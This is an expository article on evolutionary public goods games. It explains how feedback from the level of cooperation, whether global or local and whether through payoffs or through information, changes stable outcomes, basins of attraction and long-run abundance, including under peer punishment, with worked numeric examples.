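# How feedback about cooperation changes the stable outcomes of evolutionary public goods games

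## The game without feedback, and how the level of cooperation can enter it

A public goods game models cooperation in groups. Each member decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The pool then grows by a fixed factor, and every member receives an equal share of it, including those who contributed nothing. Economists run the game in laboratories with real money. Biologists use it to study organisms that make something their neighbours can also use, such as yeast cells that release an enzyme for breaking down sucrose. Hauert and McAvoy (2024) also give cooperative hunting, fisheries and climate change as examples in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*.

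In the evolutionary version of the game, each player has a strategy, and higher-earning strategies spread through the population by imitation or reproduction rather than by players reasoning about what is best for them. If the return on contributions is constant and not very large, this process settles with nobody contributing. Much recent work examines whether cooperation can last when its level affects the game, either by changing what a contribution is worth or by giving players something to respond to.

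### What the players earn

*The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) describes a typical experiment. Six strangers receive ten dollars each and may invest any part of it in a pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among all six. If everyone invests everything, each ends up with thirty dollars. But each dollar invested returns only fifty cents to its investor, so someone who keeps the ten dollars while the other five invest all of theirs ends up with thirty-five. In practice, many people contribute at the start, and contributions then decline over later rounds.

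In general a group has n members. A cooperator pays c into the pool, a defector pays nothing, and the multiplication factor r is the number by which the pool grows before the group shares it. If j members contribute, each member receives rjc/n, so the payoffs are:

- defector: rjc/n
- cooperator: rjc/n − c

Within any one group, then, a defector earns exactly c more than a cooperator. A player gains less than c by switching to defection, however, because the switch also shrinks the pool. If m of a player's n − 1 co-players contribute, the player earns rmc/n by defecting and r(m + 1)c/n − c by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns the player (1 − r/n)c more, whatever the value of m. The payoffs below are for five players, a multiplication factor of 3 and a contribution of 1.

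| Contributing co-players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector earns | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Cooperator earns | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The gap is 0.4 in every column. Sasaki and Uchida (2012), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, call this gap, (1 − r/n)c, the net cost of contributing, and point out that a defector saves it whatever the co-players do. The social dilemma arises when 1 < r < n. Members of a group of cooperators then earn more than members of a group of defectors (2 each in the example, versus 0) because r exceeds 1, but each member would still do better by not contributing because r is below n.

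The same gap separates the two strategies across a whole population, provided the population is well mixed. In *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) explain that this means a player's co-players are a random sample from an infinite population. If x is the share of cooperators, cooperators and defectors can both expect (n − 1)x contributing co-players. The average payoff of a defector is P_D = rc(n − 1)x/n, and the average payoff of a cooperator, P_C, is lower by (1 − r/n)c. In the example, when half the population cooperates, defectors average 1.2 and cooperators 0.8. The gap is smaller than c because cooperators add one contributor to their own groups and so get back part of what they put in.

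### Where the population ends up

The replicator equation turns payoffs into change over time. It makes the share of a strategy grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. For cooperators and defectors it reads

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D).

Hauert and colleagues describe one kind of individual behaviour that leads to the replicator equation. From time to time, a player picks another at random and compares payoffs. The player copies the other's strategy only if the other earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference. The factor x(1 − x) appears because a comparison can change a player's strategy only when a cooperator and a defector meet, which is rare when almost everyone plays the same strategy.

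With the payoffs of the public goods game, the equation becomes dx/dt = −(1 − r/n)c x(1 − x), or −0.4x(1 − x) in the example. An equilibrium is a state in which this rate is zero, which happens at x = 0, where everyone defects, and at x = 1, where everyone cooperates and there is no defector to copy. An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Full defection is stable because a few cooperators added to the population earn less than average and disappear. Full cooperation is unstable, since a few defectors would earn more than average and multiply. If one per cent of the population defects at the outset, the share of cooperators falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about 23 time units. The average payoff falls from almost 2 to almost zero, even though every player who switches copies someone better off.

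In the usual notation a filled circle stands for a stable equilibrium, an open circle for an unstable one, and arrows for the direction of change:

all defect ● ←——— ←——— ←——— ○ all cooperate

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the population ends there. Without feedback, and with r below n, full defection is the only stable outcome, and its basin is every state except full cooperation. Raising r towards n narrows the payoff gap between the strategies and so slows the decline of cooperation, but the decline continues as long as r stays below n. When r exceeds n, cooperation takes over, and when r equals n, the two strategies earn the same and their shares drift at random, as *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes.

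The starting share does matter in a bistable system, which has two stable equilibria with an unstable one between them:

all defect ● ←——— ○ ———→ ● all cooperate

The open circle then marks the tipping share, x*. Cooperation grows from any share above x* and shrinks from any share below it. This requires the payoff gap between the two strategies to change sign as x changes. In the plain public goods game the gap is constant, so it has no tipping share.

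Feedback can make the advantage of cooperating change sign, as a recent model of two-player games shows. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) let the payoffs depend on the current share of cooperators. When everyone cooperates, the environment is intact and the ordinary payoffs apply. When everyone defects, the environment is degraded and the payoffs for cooperating and defecting are swapped. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two cases. For example, in the intact environment a cooperator might earn 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a defector earns 2 and 0. Cooperating is then better by 1 whatever the partner does, and in the degraded environment it is worse by 1. At share x, the advantage of cooperating is therefore x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1, which is negative below one half and positive above it. Full cooperation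 and full defection are both stable, and the tipping share is one half.

If the intact payoffs had stayed fixed, this game would have reached full cooperation from any starting point that included a cooperator. Feedback created a basin of attraction for defection, so some of those starting points now lead to defection instead. Whether feedback helps or hurts cooperation therefore depends on the payoffs.

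### Two routes and two scales

The cooperation state is the current share or number of contributors. In the game without feedback, it affects how much everyone earns, but not the difference in earnings between strategies or what any player does. Feedback can change this in two ways.

Under payoff feedback, the cooperation state changes what players earn from a given choice, whether or not they know it. *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, 2025) presents the central example, a model in which the multiplication factor rises with the share of contributors. Players do not observe the cooperation state. They copy whoever earns more, as in the game without feedback, so the state affects them only through the return on contributions. There is good reason to drop the assumption of a constant return. Hauert and McAvoy, citing Archetti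 and Scheuring, note that the only reported linear public goods are the artificial ones in behavioural experiments.

Under information feedback, players see the level of cooperation, or a signal of it, and act on it. The set of strategies must then include rules such as "contribute if enough others did", but the return on a contribution may stay the same.

Someone other than the players may observe the level of cooperation. In *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015), an institution tracks the share of cooperators and switches from rewarding cooperators to fining defectors once that share passes a threshold. The players respond only to their earnings, so for them this is payoff feedback.

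In each route, feedback can be global, depending on the cooperation state of the whole population, or local, depending on that of the player's own group or neighbours. In the model of Wang and colleagues, leaving punishers aside, the multiplication factor is r = r0 + kx under global feedback and r = r0 + kj/n under local feedback. Here r0 is the baseline multiplication factor, k is the strength of the feedback, x is the fraction of the population that cooperates, and j is the number of contributors in a group of n. Setting k to zero gives the game without feedback. With r0 = 3 and k = 1, a group of five with four contributors, in a population where half cooperate, has a multiplication factor of 3.5 under global feedback and 3.8 under local feedback. A player's own contribution raises the factor under local feedback but, in an infinite population, doesn't change it under global feedback.

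All four combinations occur in everyday life. A city's recycling plant may become cheaper to run per tonne as more households sort their waste, so that each household's sorting saves more, even if no household knows how many others take part (payoff feedback, global). When five people need to push a stalled van uphill, one person's push achieves little unless the other four are pushing too (payoff feedback, local). In a drought, a water company may publish the proportion of households in the region that have cut their water use, and a family may use that figure to decide whether to cut its own, although the amount it would save doesn't depend on how many others have done so (information feedback, global). Someone in a shared flat may clean the kitchen only if most of the flatmates cleaned it the week before (information feedback, local).

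"Local" means something slightly different in a structured population. In a well-mixed population, players are regrouped at random each time, so a favourable group soon dissolves. On a lattice or network, players keep the same neighbours, and Perc and colleagues stress that the modeller must then decide both who plays with whom and who can imitate whom.

Both routes can operate at once, which makes them easy to confuse. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) separates them by keeping the payoff feedback and varying only what players can see. Two players meet repeatedly. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 1.8 in a good environment or 1.3 in a poor one. Any defection turns a good environment poor for one round. In simulations, players who could see the environment learned to cooperate consistently,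 while those who could not mostly defected. The difference comes from win-stay, lose-shift, a rule under which a player cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same choice. When players cannot see the environment, this rule is stable only if the benefit in the good environment is more than twice the cost, and 1.8 is too low. Players who can see the environment can use a variant of the rule with a weaker requirement, which these payoffs meet.

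The researchers then changed one detail, so that a pair could leave the poor environment only if at least one of them cooperated. Both populations cooperated most of the time, and the one without information cooperated more. Across the 64 games of this type whose transitions involved no chance, information made no difference in 21 and usually helped in the others, except when payoffs had almost no influence on imitation.

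Letting players see the environment also gives them more rules to choose from, a complication that payoff feedback does not have. In these games, players who could not see the environment had 16 possible rules, and players who could see it had 256. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, warn that results can depend heavily on which strategies the modeller includes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they compared a set of three strategies (always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move) with the full set of rules that use the same memory, and found that the hand-picked set overstated cooperation. If a model adds conditional cooperators but leaves out equally simple conditional defectors, an effect attributed to information may come from the choice of strategies.

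### Two questions, and a third measure for finite populations

Each form of feedback has to be judged on both whether a stable state with cooperation exists and how large its basin is, because a rule can do well on one and poorly on the other. If the tipping share is 0.95, for example, full cooperation is stable, but a population reaches it only if almost everyone already cooperates. Wang and colleagues report basin sizes as the proportion of all possible starting states that lead to each outcome. This is a convenient summary, but it treats every starting state as equally likely, and a new behaviour usually starts out rare. Even a tipping share of 0.05 stops a lone cooperator from spreading in a large population. Chen and colleagues therefore tested separately whether, under their institution, a single cooperator can take over a population of defectors and whether full cooperation can recover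 from a single defector.

Real populations are finite, so chance can move them from one state to another, and stability and basins are not enough to describe what happens. If no new strategies appear, a population of N players eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors and stays that way. If players occasionally switch strategy at random, the population moves back and forth between these two states, and the useful measure is long-run abundance, the fraction of time it spends in each. Hauert and McAvoy show that when such switches are rare, this fraction depends only on the probability that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors and the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators.

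Under their formulas, a population can spend much of its time in full cooperation even in the plain game. Take n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1 again, with 100 players. The defector's advantage is slightly larger than before, about 0.42, because a cooperator cannot be one of its own co-players. If payoffs have a weak influence on who reproduces (a selection strength of 0.01 in their model), a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.8 per cent and a lone defector with probability 1.2 per cent, and the population spends about 40 per cent of its time in full cooperation. That share falls to about 1.5 per cent at a selection strength of 0.1 and is effectively zero at 1. Full defection is the only stable equilibrium of the replicator equation in all three cases.

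Chance can also work against cooperation. In a version of the game with punishment, Hauert and colleagues found that a contributing state and a defecting state were both stable, but random shocks eventually pushed the population into defection.

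## Returns that grow with the number of contributors

The simplest payoff feedback makes each contribution worth more when more players contribute. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the multiplication factor is r0 + kx under global feedback and r0 + kj/n under local feedback. Without punishers, the direction of change depends on the average payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors. Divided by c, this difference is the cooperator's advantage per unit cost, which is r0/n − 1 at every x in the plain game.

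### The cooperator's advantage under each kind of feedback

Under global feedback, no single player in an infinite population can change the factor, so the result for the plain game still holds, with r0 + kx in place of r0:

global advantage = (r0 + kx)/n − 1

Under local feedback a player who contributes also changes the factor. Suppose that m of the n − 1 co-players contribute. By defecting, the player earns m(r0 + km/n)c/n. By cooperating, the player earns (m + 1)(r0 + k(m + 1)/n)c/n − c. Per unit of cost, cooperating is therefore better by

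r0/n + k(2m + 1)/n² − 1.

In a well-mixed population m averages (n − 1)x, which gives

local advantage = r0/n + k(2(n − 1)x + 1)/n² − 1.

In groups of five with a baseline factor of 2, a feedback strength of 2.5 and a contribution of 1, the global advantage is −0.6 + 0.5x. It rises from −0.6 when nobody cooperates to −0.1 when everybody does. Because it is always negative, defection takes over as it does without feedback, only more slowly. The local advantage is −0.5 + 0.8x, which becomes positive when x exceeds 0.625.

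| Contributing co-players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector earns | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Cooperator earns | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Gain from cooperating | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Cooperating pays when at least three of the four co-players also cooperate. The same parameters thus give different outcomes under the two kinds of feedback:

global: all defect ● ←——— ←——— ○ all cooperate

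local: all defect ● ←——— ○ ———→ ● all cooperate (x* = 0.625)

Within any mixed group, a defector earns c more than a cooperator. In a group with four contributors, the contributors earn 2.2 each and the defector earns 3.2, but that defector would have earned 3.5 by contributing. Hauert and McAvoy call defection in such a group an act of spite, because the defector loses 0.3 and each of the others loses 1.3 compared with what they would have earned if the defector had contributed. They also explain that cooperators can earn less than defectors in every mixed group and still earn more on average, because cooperators make up the difference in groups that contain only cooperators. When 90 per cent of the population cooperates, cooperators average 2.99 in this example and defectors 2.77.

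### Why local feedback helps more

Subtracting the global advantage from the local one leaves

k((n − 2)x + 1)/n²,

which is positive at every x. This difference has two parts, and both come from the player's own effect on the state of the group.

One part, k(1 − x)/n², arises because contributors count towards the state of their own group. This gives a cooperator's group, on average, a slightly larger share of contributors than the population has, so the cooperator's contribution earns a slightly higher return. The other part, k(n − 1)x/n², is usually larger. It arises because a player who contributes raises the factor applied to the co-players' contributions by k/n and receives 1/n of the resulting increase. At x = 0.625 in the example, the two parts are 0.0375 and 0.25. Together they cancel the disadvantage of 0.2875 that cooperators have at that point under global feedback.

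In a huge population, one contribution hardly moves the global state, so neither part exists. But even in a population small enough for one player to move it noticeably, cooperators would gain nothing relative to defectors, because the higher factor would benefit everyone, including the defectors whom others might copy. Hauert and McAvoy similarly point out that when a group includes the entire population, a switch to cooperation can raise the player's own payoff yet fail to spread, because it raises everybody else's payoff too and cooperators still earn c less than defectors. Local feedback favours cooperation because only the members of one group share the higher return, while the player's strategy competes with those of the whole population.

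### When the dilemma becomes a coordination game

Wang and colleagues keep r0 + k below n throughout, and state that this ensures a social dilemma in the absence of punishment. For global feedback they are right: the factor never reaches n, so defection pays more at every x. For local feedback the condition does not guarantee the usual dilemma, in which defection pays whatever the others do. Full cooperation is stable if the local advantage is positive at x = 1, which requires

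k > n(n − r0)/(2n − 1).

With n = 5 and r0 = 2, that means a feedback strength above 1.67, and the condition allows any value below 3. Between those two values the players are in a coordination game, in which cooperating is best if enough others cooperate and defecting is best otherwise. This follows from the formulas for every r0 below n, and the stability analysis in the paper's appendix gives the same threshold.

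The condition r0 + k < n limits the average return in a group of contributors, but whether full cooperation is stable depends on what the last contribution adds. In the example, four contributors produce 4 × 4 = 16 and five produce 5 × 4.5 = 22.5. The fifth contribution adds 6.5, so its contributor gets back 1.3 for contributing 1, even though the factor is only 4.5.

The condition does guarantee something else about local feedback. Setting the local advantage to zero gives the tipping share

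x* = (n² − nr0 − k)/(2k(n − 1)),

and this always exceeds one half while r0 + k is below n. The local advantage is a straight line in x, so its average over all values of x equals its value at x = 1/2, which is (r0 + k)/n − 1. If r0 + k is below n, cooperators are still at a disadvantage when they make up half the population, and the line must cross zero further to the right. Within the limits that Wang and colleagues set, then, local feedback can make full cooperation stable, but without punishers full defection always keeps the larger basin of attraction.

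Stronger feedback, beyond those limits, makes the global game bistable as well, with a tipping share of (n − r0)/k. The formulas give these outcomes for n = 5 and r0 = 2:

| Feedback strength k | r0 + k | Global feedback | Local feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | defection only | defection only |
| 2 | 4 | defection only | x* = 0.81 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | defection only | x* = 0.63 |
| 4 | 6 | x* = 0.75 | x* = 0.34 |
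| 6 | 8 | x* = 0.50 | x* = 0.19 |

Full defection remains stable in every row. It would become unstable only if a lone contributor got back more than the cost of contributing, which requires r0 > n under global feedback and r0 + k/n > n under local feedback. With r0 = 2 and n = 5, the local feedback strength k would have to exceed 15.

### When returns diminish

Returns can also fall as more players contribute. Two fishing boats may find a shoal faster than one, but a tenth boat adds little. Hauert and McAvoy cover both directions with a factor that changes in a straight line from r1, when one member of the group contributes, to rn, when all do. Local feedback is the case r1 = r0 + k/n and rn = r0 + k. The cooperator's advantage per unit cost is (r1 + 2x(rn − r1))/n − 1. (Their payoff equations print r1 − rn inside the bracket, but their formula for the equilibrium requires rn − r1.)

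The outcome depends on two numbers. The first contribution to an empty pool adds r1 to what the group shares, and the last contribution to a nearly full pool adds 2rn − r1, both in units of c. A contribution pays for itself if it adds more than n, because the contributor receives one nth of it. This gives four regimes, illustrated here for groups of five:

| First contribution | Last contribution | Outcome | Example (r1, rn) |
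|---|---|---|---|
| does not pay | does not pay | full defection | 2.2, 3 |
| does not pay | pays | full defection or full cooperation, depending on the start | 2.5, 4.5 |
| pays | does not pay | stable mixture of cooperators and defectors | 6, 3.5 |
| pays | pays | full cooperation | 6, 6 |

The stable mixture is possible only with diminishing returns. In the third example, the five successive contributions add 6, 4.75, 3.5, 2.25 and 1. Contributing pays only for a player whose co-players all defect, so cooperators do well when they are rare and badly when they are common. Both full states are unstable, and the population settles at x = (n − r1)/(2(rn − r1)), which is 0.2:

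all defect ○ ———→ ● ←——— ←——— ○ all cooperate

Whether feedback increases cooperation here depends on the comparison. Hauert and McAvoy compare each case with a constant factor halfway between r1 and rn, which here is 4.75. That is below the group size, so everyone would defect, and diminishing returns appear to sustain some cooperation. In the notation r0 + kj/n, however, the same game has a baseline of 6.625 and a feedback strength of −3.125. Without the feedback, the factor would be a constant 6.625 and everyone would cooperate. Even by the more favourable first comparison, the gain is limited, because Hauert and McAvoy's equilibrium formula implies that cooperators never make up more than a quarter of the mixture when the halfway factor is below n.

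Hauert and McAvoy find that, with r1 and rn held fixed, the share of cooperators in the mixture falls as groups grow, and under increasing returns the basin of full cooperation shrinks. If individuals also change strategy at random at a low, steady rate, mixed states replace full cooperation and full defection, and returns must rise more steeply for the population to have two stable states.

The four regimes also arise when the relationship is nonlinear. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) uses an older rule under which each further contribution adds a fixed multiple of what the previous one added. The amounts added by the first and last contributions again determine the regime. If the multiple is above 1 (synergy), the population can be bistable, and if it is below 1 (discounting), the population can settle at a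 mixture of cooperators and defectors.

A fifth outcome appears when the two kinds of return occur together. Llabrés and colleagues let players take part in games of two sizes, with discounting in one and synergy in the other. They found cases in which a mixture and full cooperation are both stable. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, obtain the same outcome with a single group size, when each group faces discounting with a fixed probability and synergy otherwise. Suppose that groups of five face discounting 80 per cent of the time, that each further contribution adds 50 per cent less than the one before under discounting and 50 per cent more under synergy, and that the first contribution adds 6. By their formula, a few cooperators can invade a population of defectors, but they stall at about 18 per cent. Full cooperation is also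 stable, and the population reaches it only from a starting share above about 74 per cent:

all defect ○ ———→ ● ←——— ○ ———→ ● all cooperate

Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) show in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* that a game with two strategies and groups of n can in principle have up to n − 1 equilibria between full defection and full cooperation. Each one requires the gain from cooperating to change sign again as the number of contributing co-players rises. In a straight-line model like the one in the first table, the gain changes sign at most once.

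### Returns that rise and then level off

Many public goods need a minimum effort before they are worth much, and beyond some point further effort adds little. The benefit then follows an S-shaped, or sigmoidal, curve. A sharp threshold is the extreme case, and *Beneficial laggards* gives the solution for groups of three in which every member receives a benefit b if at least two contribute. A player's contribution matters only if exactly one of the two co-players contributes, which happens with probability 2x(1 − x). The advantage of cooperating is therefore 2bx(1 − x) − c, and it is zero at

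x = 1/2 ± (1/2)√(1 − 2c/b).

If the cost is 0.32 of the benefit, these points are 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2 contributors are too rare to reach the threshold often enough, and cooperation dies out. Above 0.8 most groups would reach it anyway, so defectors do better. Between the two, cooperation grows. The population therefore ends either with no contributors or with 80 per cent:

all defect ● ←——— ○ ———→ ● ←——— ○ all cooperate

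This game can also show hysteresis, meaning that undoing a change in conditions does not undo its effect. Suppose 80 per cent of a population contributes and the cost rises above half the benefit. The two interior equilibria meet at 50 per cent and vanish (a saddle-node bifurcation), and cooperation disappears. If the cost then returns to 0.32 of the benefit, a mixture with 80 per cent contributors is stable again, but the population stays at full defection unless something raises the share of contributors above 20 per cent.

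The threshold need not be sharp. Archetti (2013) explains in *Dynamics of growth factor production in monolayers of cancer cells* that with a sharp threshold, contributing is worthwhile only when one's own contribution brings the group to the threshold, whereas with a smooth curve it can be worthwhile at other times too. Both interior equilibria disappear as the curve flattens into a straight line. According to *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations*, steeper curves allow a stable mixture at higher costs of contributing but give it a smaller basin of attraction, so random fluctuations can more easily destroy it.

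Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019), in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, use a smooth benefit curve to model cells that secrete a growth factor. Producer cells bear a cost, and all cells within a neighbourhood of n cells benefit. The model uses the average composition of a neighbourhood. If a fraction y of the population produces, a producer's neighbourhood contains a fraction (1 + (n − 1)y)/n of producers and a non-producer's contains (n − 1)y/n. The difference of 1/n arises because a producer is part of its own neighbourhood, which also gives producers their advantage in local feedback. This difference shrinks as n grows, so small neighbourhoods favour producers and large ones favour non-producers.

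The researchers fitted this model to earlier laboratory measurements of pancreatic cancer cells, some of which produced insulin-like growth factor 2. With few nutrients in the medium (5 per cent serum) and an average neighbourhood of 22 cells, the fitted curve has an unstable equilibrium at 23.5 per cent producers and a stable one at 78.4 per cent. At higher serum concentrations, the stable mixture disappears. The researchers predicted these equilibria from four days of growth and did not observe the populations reaching them. The experiments did not measure neighbourhood size, so the researchers tried every value from 4 to 40.

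The fitted values also show how large the hysteresis could be. According to the model's growth formula, the mixture exists only in neighbourhoods of 27 cells or fewer. If the growth factor spread further and 28 cells shared it, producers would die out. Shrinking neighbourhoods back to 22 cells would not restore them, because a few new producers would be far below the 23.5 per cent they need to spread. A few producers could spread only if neighbourhoods shrank to 13 cells or fewer. Kimmel and colleagues also saw hysteresis in simulations where they divided a population into compartments and varied the number of compartments without resetting the population.

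### How often a finite population cooperates

All these results concern infinite populations. In a finite population, the question is how much time the players spend in each of the two full states. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) answer it in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* for a factor r(j) that can depend in any way on the number of contributors j in a group.

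Players again compare payoffs in random pairs, and here one copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−sD)), where D is the amount by which the other earns more and s is the selection strength. The theorem assumes weak selection (a small s) and rare mutation, meaning that one strategy takes over before the next random switch of strategy occurs. Cooperation is then more common than defection in the long run if

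r(n) > n(N − 1)/(N − n).

For groups of five in a population of 100, the right-hand side of the condition is 5.21. The condition includes only the factor for a group made up entirely of cooperators, so the factors for one to four contributors make no difference.

A more general result by Gokhale and Traulsen shows why. In a large population, cooperation takes over from defection more often than the reverse if the gains from cooperating, summed over every possible number of contributing co-players, exceed zero. In a public goods game, a cooperator with two contributing co-players and a defector with three are both in groups with three contributors, so they receive the same share of the pool. These two shares enter the sum with opposite signs and cancel. Every other share cancels in the same way except the one from a group with n contributors, which cannot include a defector. The sum is therefore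 r(n) − n. In the first table, the gains of −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 add up to −0.5, which is 4.5 − 5. The threshold is slightly above n in a finite population because players cannot be their own co-players, and it rises without limit as the group approaches the size of the whole population.

Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three rules in simulations with N = 100 and n = 5. The multiplication factor r rises steadily with the number of contributors under the first rule and falls under the second. Under the third, it stays at 1.1 until all five contribute and then jumps. When the three rules had the same r(5), cooperators were about equally common under all of them, and cooperation overtook defection at the predicted value.

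The theorem covers local feedback, for which r(n) is r0 + k. It does not cover global feedback, but the same sum is easy to calculate. Under global feedback, the factor is the same for everyone in a given population state, so no terms cancel and the sum depends on the factor's average over all states, r0 + k/2. The feedback strength needed for cooperation is therefore twice as large. With a baseline of 2, it is 3.21 under local feedback and 6.42 under global feedback. The table gives the calculated share of time spent in full cooperation for the first example (n = 5, r0 = 2, k = 2.5) in a population of 100.

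| Selection strength | No feedback | Global feedback | Local feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 35% | 41% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.0001% |

Local feedback helps most, and in an infinite population it would make full cooperation stable. The finite population in this example still spends less than half its time cooperating, and almost none when selection is strong, because full cooperation is easier to leave than to enter. To displace cooperators, defectors must spread from one player to about a third of the population, and their disadvantage over that stretch is never more than about 0.25. To displace defectors, cooperators must spread from one player to about two thirds of the population, against a disadvantage that starts at about 0.52. At a selection strength of 1, a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators about once in 1,600 attempts,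 while a lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors about once in a billion.

The state with the larger basin can be the less common one. This does not happen under straight-line feedback in a large population, where Hauert and McAvoy show that rn > n is the same condition as x* < 1/2. Suppose instead that the factor is 1.1 until all five members contribute and 5.5 when they do. The tipping share is then about 0.65, so full defection has the larger basin, but the population spends more of its time cooperating because 5.5 exceeds the threshold of 5.21. Defectors have the advantage over a wider range of states, but cooperators' advantage near full cooperation is large enough to outweigh it.

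Cooperation can be more common than defection in the long run without spreading easily when rare. For increasing straight-line returns, weak selection and a large population, Hauert and McAvoy find that a lone cooperator invades more successfully than a strategy with no effect on payoffs only if x* is below one third. When x* is between one third and two thirds, each strategy is worse than neutral at invading the other. Local feedback with k = 4 falls in this range (x* = 0.34 in the table of feedback strengths). Cooperation is more common there mainly because lone defectors fail even more often than lone cooperators.

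*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) shows that with two strategies and this copying rule, the strategy that is more common under weak selection remains so at any selection strength. However, the result is specific to this rule. In a three-player game, replacing the copying curve with another of nearly the same shape caused the ranking to reverse as selection grew stronger.

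## The same returns when some players punish defectors

Wang and colleagues combine these returns with peer punishment, in which some players give up some of their own payoff to fine defectors. Within the limits the researchers set, full defection has the larger basin of attraction under local feedback and takes over completely under global feedback.

Peer punishment is vulnerable to second-order free riders, who contribute but leave the fining to others. Fining lowers the punisher's own payoff, so these players earn more than punishers do. If they replace the punishers, nobody is left to deter defection. Wang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of feedback ease this problem under certain conditions.

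### Adding fines to the payoffs

The model adds a third strategy to cooperation and defection. Punishers contribute c, as cooperators do, and then fine every defector in their group an amount β, at a cost to themselves of γ per fine. They do this whatever the level of cooperation.

The population is again infinite and well mixed, with a share x of cooperators, z of punishers and y = 1 − x − z of defectors. Both kinds of contributor count towards the feedback, so the factor under global feedback is now r0 + k(x + z).

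The examples below use groups of five, a contribution of 1, a fine of 0.1 and, unless stated otherwise, a punishment cost of 0.01. Suppose the factor is a constant 3.5 and a defector meets four punishers. The defector receives 2.8 from the pool and loses 0.4 in fines, which leaves 2.4. Each punisher earns 1.79. The defector still earns the most in the group, but would have earned 2.5 by contributing. The fines work because they total more than the net cost of contributing, which is 0.3. They don't have to match the full contribution of 1.

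Across the population, a defector meets (n − 1)z punishers on average and a punisher meets (n − 1)y defectors. The average payoffs therefore differ as follows:

- cooperator minus defector: β(n − 1)z − (net cost of contributing)
- cooperator minus punisher: γ(n − 1)y

Feedback lowers the net cost in the first line. It doesn't affect the second, because cooperators and punishers contribute the same amount to the pool and get the same amount back.

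### The triangle of population states

Since the shares of cooperators, defectors and punishers sum to one, every population state is a point in a triangle whose corners are populations of only one type. The side between cooperators and defectors represents the game without punishers. On the side between punishers and defectors, fines can create a tipping share even when returns are constant.

There are no defectors on the side between cooperators and punishers, so nobody pays or collects a fine. As Sasaki and Uchida explain, selection then favors neither strategy, and every mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

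The stability of such a mixture depends on how many punishers it contains. If there are enough when a few defectors appear, the defectors earn less than everyone else and die out. The population returns to full contribution, but with slightly fewer punishers and more cooperators than before, because punishing the defectors lowered the punishers' payoffs. If there are too few punishers, the defectors spread.

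### The least share of punishers

When almost everyone contributes, a defector expects to pay β(n − 1)z in fines. Full contribution is stable if this exceeds the net cost of contributing in a population of contributors. Solving for z gives the smallest share of punishers that will do:

- no feedback: c(n − r0)/(βn(n − 1))
- global feedback: c(n − r0 − k)/(βn(n − 1))
- local feedback: c(n² − nr0 − k − 2k(n − 1))/(βn²(n − 1))

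Global feedback simply replaces r0 with r0 + k, the factor when everyone contributes. Local feedback lowers the threshold by a further ck/(βn²), because a contributor also raises the factor of its own group. With a feedback strength of 0.5, the expected fine is 0.4z and the thresholds are:

| Baseline factor | Feedback | Net cost of contributing | Least share of punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | none | 0.30 | 0.75 |
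| 3.5 | global | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | local | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 4.3 | none | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 4.3 | global | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 4.3 | local | −0.04 | below zero |

In the last row, contributing pays for itself when everyone else contributes, so full cooperation is stable without any punishers. In the diagrams below, which use a baseline factor of 3.5, each circle covers a twentieth of the side between cooperators and punishers:

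no feedback: all cooperate ○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○●●●●● all punish

global: all cooperate ○○○○○○○○○○●●●●●●●●●● all punish

local: all cooperate ○○○○○○●●●●●●●●●●●●●● all punish

The cost of punishing, γ, does not appear in any of the thresholds because punishers incur it only when there are defectors to fine, and there are hardly any when almost everyone contributes.

### Which outcomes are stable, and from where

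Wang and colleagues find three regions of parameter values. In region I the threshold is above one, so even a population made up entirely of punishers cannot keep defectors out. In region II it lies between zero and one. In region III, which only local feedback can produce, it is below zero. For a fine of 0.1 and a feedback strength of 0.5, the regions cover these baseline factors:

| Stable outcomes | No feedback | Global feedback | Local feedback |
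|---|---|---|---|
| I: full defection only | below 3 | below 2.5 | below 2.1 |
| II: full defection, or full contribution with enough punishers | 3 to 5 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| III: full defection, or full contribution with any mixture | never | never | 4.1 to 4.5 |

The upper limits come from the condition that r0 + k stays below n, which also keeps global feedback out of region III.

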